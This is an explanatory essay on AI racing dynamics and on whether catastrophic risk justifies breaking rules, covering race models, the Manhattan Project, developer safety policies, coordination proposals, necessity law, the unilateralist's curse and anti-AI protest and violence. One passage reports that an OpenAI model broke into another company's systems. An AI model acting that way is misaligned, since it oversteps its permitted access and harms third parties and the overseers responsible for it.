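Large reviews confirm that companies do not all respond to poor performance in the same way. In *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, Verver, van Zelst and colleagues combined 259 effects from 154 studies. Most of those studies started from the prediction that companies respond more to bad results than to good ones, but the relationships they found varied widely. Another meta-analysis, of 205 studies, suggests that the people in charge account for some of the variation.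 Managers' experience and expertise affected how companies responded to performance below target, while pay and incentives mattered when performance was above target.

Some of the variation comes from what researchers count as risk. Kacperczyk (2015) points out that many studies treat any large change, such as buying another company, as risk-taking. But a large change can also reduce risk, as when a struggling manufacturer sells its most volatile division. Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, separate how often people take risks from how much they stake. A poker player who folds nearly every hand but occasionally bets everything is cautious by the first measure and reckless by the second. In their simulations, the choice of definition changed how well organisations performed and how many survived.

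Threat changes how much risk people and companies take, but the evidence doesn't show that it consistently makes them take more or less. Knowing what managers are trying to reach or avoid, and whether they have dealt with a similar situation before, helps predict whether they will take big risks when they expect disaster.

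## The argument that someone else will build it

A company may expect a disaster because of what its rivals are about to do. Its managers can then argue that refusing to build a dangerous system would only leave the work to somebody less careful. For AI, the argument runs:

1. If we don't build dangerous AI, others will.
2. Our version would be safer than theirs.
3. Being first, or among the first, would let us reduce the danger from everybody's AI.
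4. The danger that we add is therefore acceptable.

If others will build it anyway, the baseline risk is high even if one developer abstains. As with the asteroid, a high baseline alone does not justify taking a risk. The argument also requires that building a safer version and being first would reduce the risk enough to satisfy the survival rule.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% if a company stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, with a system that carries a 10% risk. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 17%. But one more competitor may make the others hurry. If the risk from a rival's system rises above about 24%, the company has increased the overall risk by joining. If its example instead makes rivals more careful, so that their risk falls to 16%, the overall risk drops to about 14%. The company's effect on its rivals can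 matter more than the safety of its own system, because a rival will probably finish first.

Companies also create the baseline for one another. In Häggström's summary of the industry's history, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence to benefit humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company gave the others one more rival to worry about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI founder Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him.

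Five companies might each be willing to stop if the other four did. Each could truthfully say that the danger exists whether or not it takes part, but there would be no danger if all five stopped. If each also believed it was the most careful, at least four would be wrong. Häggström compares this reasoning, when combined with commercial incentives, to always betraying one's partner in a game that rewards cooperation, and adds that explaining the behaviour doesn't excuse it.

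### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

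A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers, A and B, with e and µ both equal to 1, who don't know how capable either of them is. Each wants only to maximise its chance of winning without a disaster. Suppose at first that they can choose between 100% and 80% safety:

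| Choices | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A chooses 80%, B chooses 100% | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| A chooses 100%, B chooses 80% | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| Both choose 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If B chooses 100% safety, A does better by cutting its own, because its chance of success rises from 50% to 54%. If B chooses 80%, A still does better by cutting, because its chance rises from 32% to 40%. B reasons the same way, so both cut. Each then has a 40% chance of success instead of 50%, and together they create a 20% chance of disaster that neither wanted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

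If the developers can choose any level of safety, they cut it further. If B chooses 100% safety, A does best by choosing about 82%. B then does best by choosing about 70%, and A responds with about 62%. They stop at 50%, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each developer's chance of success has fallen to 25%.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for any number of teams, any level of enmity up to 1 and three states of knowledge. With µ equal to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

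| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in all these cases. A team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Enmity also raises the danger, because a hostile team has more to gain by beating its rivals.

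More surprisingly, knowledge also raises the danger. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival it hates keeps 20% safety, because even a rival that took no precautions could not overtake it. With five teams, the average lead is only one sixth. Teams that know nobody's capability can't tell when the race is close, so they don't cut safety in response.

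The danger also depends on how much speed a team gains by being careless. If µ doubles to 2, skill matters more than risk-taking, and two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions even when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards methods where carelessness adds little speed.

The model also applies to the argument that someone else will build it. Suppose a company doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and its rival will stay at 50% safety whatever happens. If the company stays out, the chance of disaster is 50%. If it takes part with full precautions, it wins one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls to about 44%. Its best choice is to cut its safety to 83%, which lets it win more often and brings the chance of disaster just below 43%. So the argument works in this case, but nearly all the benefit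 comes from taking part with full precautions. Cutting safety to 83% lowers the chance of disaster by only about one more percentage point, and cutting it to 50%, like the rival, would eliminate the benefit.

The answer changes if the rival is careless only because it has competition. In that case the company could remove the danger by withdrawing, because the rival would have nobody left to beat and would take full precautions. Anyone who makes the argument therefore needs to know whether the rivals would still be careless without the race.

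Armstrong and colleagues also assume that enough precautions make an AI completely safe. People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky think nobody yet knows how to do that. In their view, every team's safety level, s, is close to zero, so it hardly matters which team wins.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a standard result in economics, that companies should delay an irreversible investment that could go badly wrong. But in its model, rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe is if the winner gains a large advantage and everybody shares the catastrophe. Many people expect instead that a large enough catastrophe would frighten rivals into stopping.

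Suppose, for example, that a rival is about to launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that launching yours first carries the same 10% chance. Because the risk is the same either way, only the prize for launching first affects the choice. But if launching first raises the risk even slightly, the size of the catastrophe matters too. If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the prize is good, an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points cancels the prize.

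*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing believe they face. It then argues that they have misjudged what they stand to gain, because racing increases several risks, may bring smaller rewards than they expect, and makes opponents more likely to race too.

In the two-developer example, halving the enmity ends the prisoner's dilemma. If e is 0.5, a developer gets 0.75 when both choose 100% safety and 0.70 when it alone cuts to 80%, so it has no reason to cut first. If its rival has already cut, though, it gets 0.60 by cutting too and 0.59 by staying at 100%. With only these two levels available, each developer does best to copy the other. A developer that trusts its rival to choose 100% safety can then do the same out of self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could even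 drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Companies could make winning the race less important by promising to share extreme profits, since a company that would receive a share even if it lost has less reason to cut corners on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such promises using the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Who suffers from a failure also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but only they suffer if something goes wrong. That assumption fits a company whose faulty product ruins its reputation, but not extinction, which would kill careful developers too.

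### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began with the same argument. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was conceivable, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, hated the idea of such a weapon but concluded that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

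The project had an added risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible. LA-602, a later report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, found that the burning nitrogen would lose more energy as radiation than it released, so the reaction would die out.

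As Häggström points out, LA-602 nevertheless ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. He presents the first test, in July 1945, as going ahead despite this doubt. But LA-602 dates from 1946, so its closing sentence can't show what the people who ordered the test had heard beforehand.

Arthur Compton ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. This famous story is doubtful, because LA-602 contains no such probability and Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible. A real three-in-a-million chance would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population in 1945.

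In his memoirs Compton had taken a stricter view, writing that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The two dangers were different in kind, because humanity might one day recover from a Nazi victory. We can't use the survival rule to weigh them against each other without estimating how bad each one is. If a Nazi victory were 1% as bad as extinction, removing a 50% chance of it would justify at most a 0.5% chance of extinction. People who defend AI development as a way to keep the technology from authoritarian governments face the same problem.

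The baseline was also mistaken. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small. Late in 1944, Allied investigators concluded from documents captured in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb. Rotblat learned around then that the Germans had given up, and left the project at the end of the year. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience.

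The other scientists carried on, and in 1985 Rotblat recalled the reasons they had given him. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the bomb was first tested ten weeks later.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given the evidence in 1939, but when that fear disappeared, people found other reasons to finish the work. Someone who builds a dangerous technology because of a rival should therefore say in advance what news about the rival would make them stop. The American bomb also helped create the next baseline, since the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949.

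One important difference from AI is that Allied physicists could hardly have proposed mutual inspections to their German counterparts during a war, whereas the heads of AI companies can talk to each other.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, the company may lower its own safeguards in response to a competitor. This applies if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the baseline risk of severe harm and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and it then has to meet three conditions:

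- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The argument that someone else will build it is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get help making a weapon from a rival's model, refusing the same help prevents less harm. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system is a new danger even if one already exists.

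Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when it appeared. One problem is that it ties the limit on OpenAI's safeguards to its least careful competitor, so if that competitor relaxes twice, OpenAI may relax twice and still be the more careful of the two. Small increases in risk also add up across developers, as they do across releases. If ten developers each raised the overall risk by half a percentage point, an amount none of them considered meaningful, together they would raise it by five points. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

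Anthropic's change was more public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

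Anthropic (2026) gives three more reasons in the announcement it published with the policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the case for asking other companies to act was weak. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security against theft by powerful states "currently not possible". Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

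The table of two developers only partly supports Anthropic's argument. A developer that takes full precautions while its rival takes 80% of them will usually lose the race, but it lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 14%. If it stops altogether, the chance stays at 20% unless the rival slows down too. The model leaves out safety research, which is a large part of Anthropic's case.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where Armstrong and colleagues'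 model predicts the fewest precautions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, it has to describe how its rivals compare. If this reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic later clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit.

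Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety promises. On 18 November 2026, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause.

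In defence, Amodei argues that a careful company changes how its rivals behave. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. This is some evidence that being among the leaders reduces the danger from everybody's AI, though nobody knows what those companies would have done otherwise. Such influence also makes the change of February 2026 more serious, because rivals who copied a promise to pause may copy its removal. Amodei admits that Anthropic's influence is strongest when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

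Since then, both companies have slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned run of one kind on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI acted after one of its models broke into another company's systems and a second, Astra, showed signs of reaching a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic's delay in November was also voluntary. These pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a while, but not that it would accept losing its place to a rival.

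### Slowing down together

Companies could lower the baseline through an agreement, whereas a company that takes its rivals' behaviour as fixed can only respond to it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed such an approach in three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, to let them check whether it kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

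He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

The evaluators matter because every developer has a reason to cheat. In the two-developer example, an agreement on full precautions raises each developer's chance of success from 40% to 50%, but a developer that secretly cheated would have a 54% chance. Suppose the agreement collapses and both developers go back to 80% safety if the evaluators catch the cheating in time. Cheating is then worse for a developer than keeping the agreement if its chance of getting caught exceeds about 31%. So the evaluators don't have to be perfect, as long as they catch the cheating before the cheater gains a lead. Learning that a rival is careful doesn't have the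 same effect as learning that it is close behind, which makes the race more dangerous in the model.

Other developers reacted warmly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreeing that the industry needs to control its pace. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

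Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If he is right, companies could stay within the limit and still build more dangerous models, and the baseline would hardly change.

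Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share invites the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone equally would help preserve its lead. The rule could still be a good one, but the company's stake in it is a reason for someone else to write it.

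Governments have been less willing to slow down. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Brockman and Musk, signed an accord on "super intelligence". It commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* mentions no limit on pace and quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that the accord is not legally enforceable. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

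Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt instead. Their draft agreement bans any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little below what many near-frontier models of 2025 needed, and requires approval for training above 10²². Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the agreement could create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of racing.

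Amodei rejects a halt and says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. This limits how long American companies could slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which could lengthen the American lead but could also deepen the hostility between the two countries. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is no safer than before if its lead and enmity both double.

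## When danger is said to suspend ordinary rules

The survival rule compares a person's chances of living and ignores what she does to improve them. If the woman in the burning house could escape only by pushing a stranger off a ladder, under the rule her better odds would count but the harm to the stranger would not. Most people think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do good. People who expect a catastrophe sometimes argue that the danger is great enough to justify setting aside the rules against such acts.

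### Rules with a breaking point

In deontological moral theories, some acts are wrong even if they would have better results than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses a case in which a hidden nuclear bomb will kill many people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. An absolutist deontologist would refuse, however many people would die. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

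Threshold deontologists think moral rules bind until the results of obeying them become bad enough, at which point consequences determine what is right. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two people but permissible to do so to save a thousand. In a sliding-scale version, worse acts have higher thresholds, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

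A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, a person may not torture somebody to save 999 people but may do so to save 1,000. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions, such as the one between bald and not bald, have no exact border. This reply is fair when everybody knows how many lives are at stake, but it helps less when people dispute the probabilities.

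Extinction would kill about eight billion people. If moral rules may be broken to save an average of 1,000 lives, a one-in-eight-million chance of preventing extinction is enough to justify breaking them. Almost anyone could claim that almost any crime had that chance, so the rules would hardly ever rule anything out. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by requiring that the disaster is likely and that the act would probably prevent it, but then has to say how likely each must be.

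In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney raises a similar problem about people who don't know whether an action would break a moral rule. A common proposal is to let them act if the probability of breaking the rule is below some limit, but any particular limit seems arbitrary. An AI company is in this position when it releases a model that might kill people. A fixed limit for each release would also let the risks of many releases add up, as Häggström warned.

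### Britain's supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of such an exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer thought that a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill, could override the rule that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians. The danger has to be both imminent and extreme, far worse than an ordinary defeat. The imminent loss of a border province would not qualify because it is not extreme enough, and neither would a murderous tyranny that might arise in fifty years, because it is not imminent.

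Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, no other great power was fighting alongside Britain, and bombers were almost its only means of striking Germany. At night, their crews could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a city. Walzer considered Nazi rule evil enough to meet the second condition, and thought that bombing cities might have been defensible while a German victory seemed close.

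By the end of 1941 the Soviet Union and the United States were both at war with Germany, and Britain was no longer so close to defeat. But the heaviest bombing raids came later, including the one on Dresden in February 1945. Walzer concluded that most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after the emergency had passed.

The early raids may also have achieved little. A British study of August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The danger was real and extreme, but that did not make the bombing an effective response.

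Walzer also held that leaders who override the rule are still guilty of killing innocent people, even if they had to do it. He was much less willing to extend the exception to private individuals, who may not normally kill bystanders to save themselves.

Critics object that the people who declare an emergency often gain from it, as when a government wants to win a war or a commander wants to use his bombers. Emergencies also tend to outlast their causes. American scientists, for example, finished the atomic bomb after learning that Germany didn't have one. In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that evolution has made people good at finding noble reasons to seize power, so anyone who concludes that breaking a moral rule would benefit everyone should suspect their own reasoning.

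### What a claim of necessity has to show

Philosophers and lawyers usually judge claims of necessity by some version of four tests. A high baseline risk helps with only some of them:

| Test | What it asks | Does a higher baseline risk help to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Does somebody have to act now? | Only if the danger is also near |
| Last resort | Is there no lawful or less harmful way? | No |
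| Likely success | Would the act reduce the danger? | No |
| Proportion | Would it prevent more harm than it does? | Yes, if it is likely to succeed |

If someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% over ten years, spread evenly, the risk in the first year is about 5%. They will probably have more time after that to try other methods and find out whether they were wrong.

Someone who thinks the danger justifies breaking the law may think the risk is high precisely because lawful campaigns will fail. He needs separate evidence that they will fail, and whatever would make a campaign fail, such as the enormous demand for AI, would often make a crime fail too.

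Even the test of proportion depends less on the baseline than he might expect. Raising q from 10% to 90% multiplies the expected benefit of an act by nine, but he could easily overestimate r by a factor of a thousand, especially if he works alone and tells nobody who might disagree. If he is 80% sure that an act meets each of the four tests, and the tests are independent, he should be only 41% sure that it meets all four.

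Californian courts apply a stricter version. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a standard instruction to juries, requires defendants to prove that each of these statements is more likely true than not:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm.
2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. They did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
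4. They believed that the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
6. They had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The necessity defence also applies to less dramatic cases. In one case cited in the instruction, a homeless man could plead necessity for sleeping in a park, because lack of sleep is arguably a significant harm and he couldn't afford a lawful place to stay.

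Perceived probability determines only whether the fourth requirement is met. The man who jumped out of a window because of a smoking toaster sincerely believed he had to, but a jury might say that a reasonable person would have checked the kitchen. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, which guides federal courts in the western United States, also calls for an objective standard.

The sixth requirement is hard for AI companies to meet, since a company that says it must build dangerous AI because its rivals are racing has usually helped to start the race.

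### The unilateralist's curse

Honest people who apply these tests will sometimes make mistakes, and those mistakes are more dangerous when any one person can act without the others' agreement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Nearly all of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so his judgement decides the matter for everyone.

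Take ten people who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them makes the mistake is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. Somebody therefore acts 65% of the time. In general, for N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 10%, the results are much better if the group takes a vote:

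| People able to act | Chance that somebody wrongly acts alone | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 20 | 88% | less than 1 in a million |

The group in the example can go wrong even though nobody in it is selfish or biased, because the most favourable estimate decides, and in a large group that estimate is usually too high. The same thing happens at auctions. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

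A vote helps only to the extent that people have thought about the matter separately. If all ten people relied on the same forecast, any error in it would mislead them all, and the chance of a harmful act would be 10% whether they voted or not.

A high perceived baseline can make someone more willing to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Rotblat, whose fear of a German bomb turned out to be mistaken. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues, and Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project. When people disagree about q, the person with the highest estimate will often be the one who acts.

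Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence first, unless sharing it is itself the dangerous act. They can also require an act's estimated value to be some margin above zero. In one example, where the true values and the errors in estimating them are both typically about 1 in size, each person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two people, and 1 when there are four. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought" by obeying a law or holding a vote while continuing to disagree.

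The main objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Many scientists and reformers also defied their contemporaries, and people are now glad they did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved the past, but they reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the scholars of past ages may have been too obedient for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people can reduce the problem by treating others' restraint as evidence, which is close to what the principle already recommends.

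The historical objection is persuasive for leaks and scientific heresies, because society can usually survive the bad ones and benefit from the good ones, but it is much weaker for an act that could kill everyone.

### Developers acting alone

If five companies could each launch a powerful AI system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own system safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would launch a dangerous system. This calculation is for companies that care only about the common good. Commercial pressure would raise the figure, and so would fear of rivals, because a company that considers its competitors reckless sees more reason to launch first.

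A frightened developer might do something more drastic, such as using its AI to disable a rival's computers. If the rival were days away from launching an uncontrollable system, the danger would be imminent. But the developer could warn the government instead, the attack might start a war, and the developer might be wrong about the rival's system. It would also be deciding that it should control everyone else's technology, a kind of conclusion Yudkowsky advises people to distrust in his essay.

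Scientists have responded to possible danger with restraint before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

An agreement that needs unanimous support has the opposite weakness, because whoever is most pessimistic about it can block it. If ten developers all had to join a beneficial pause, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the pause would fail about 65% of the time. National laws can bind companies within one country, but the country most optimistic about a dangerous project may still permit it.

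A vote among the developers would avoid the need for unanimity, but it would leave out most of the people at risk. It would also be skewed because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who think a project is a bad idea often never acquire the ability to carry it out. Scientists and investors who stayed out of AI because they thought it was too dangerous would have no vote.

### A blockade in San Francisco

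Protesters who break the law also act without general agreement, but they usually put much less at risk. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI, chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that the police offered to let them continue on a public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused, and somebody cut the chain.

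Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and Stop AI activist tried after blockading OpenAI's headquarters, pleaded necessity. Her lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the danger, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at UC Berkeley, testified for the defence. The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four minor offences in June 2026, but the judge dismissed one because of free-speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began a seven-day jail term on 14 August, and IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

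Even a juror who put the risk of extinction at 50% could have rejected the defence, because there was a lawful place to protest nearby and locking one door for a few hours was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Stop AI has now begun to try another route, lobbying city legislators, because, as Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

The moral case for the blockade is stronger than the legal one. On a sliding scale, where more harmful acts need stronger justification, inconveniencing office workers needs little, and Kaufmyn acted openly and accepted the punishment. If she mainly wanted to alert the public, she had some success, since her jailing drew international coverage, whereas an early press conference about the trial had attracted one news outlet.

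### Violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, burning a gate but injuring nobody. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reported that the police found him with a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Details about the suspect's mental health also emerged in July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). It is therefore uncertain how far his beliefs about AI explain the attack.

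Even if extinction were likely, an attack like this would be unjustified. Lawful ways to oppose AI were available, and nobody had shown that a catastrophe was about to happen. If Altman had died, OpenAI would have found another chief executive and its rivals would have carried on, so his death would have reduced the risk by practically nothing. That makes the attack disproportionate, however high the risk was to begin with. Violence could even increase the danger by making companies more secretive and discrediting people who argue for safety.

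People who take extinction seriously have given similar reasons, as well as moral ones. Yudkowsky wrote in "Death With Dignity" that he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and that no such act would save it in real life. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about AI risk, told reporters after the attack that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Stop AI, says the companies have "put a gun to all of our heads", but he calls for non-violent direct action.

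The argument that violence doesn't work may not, by itself, dissuade someone who thinks he has found the one attack that would. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to keep the rule against violence even then. Among the many people who fear AI, the one who concludes that an attack would work is likely to be one of the most mistaken, and he can't undo a killing.

Critics say that warnings of extinction invite violence, whether or not the people giving them intend it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's opponents of inspiring the attack on Sam Altman's home. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. PauseAI, a campaign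 group, said the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages, none of them an explicit call for violence.

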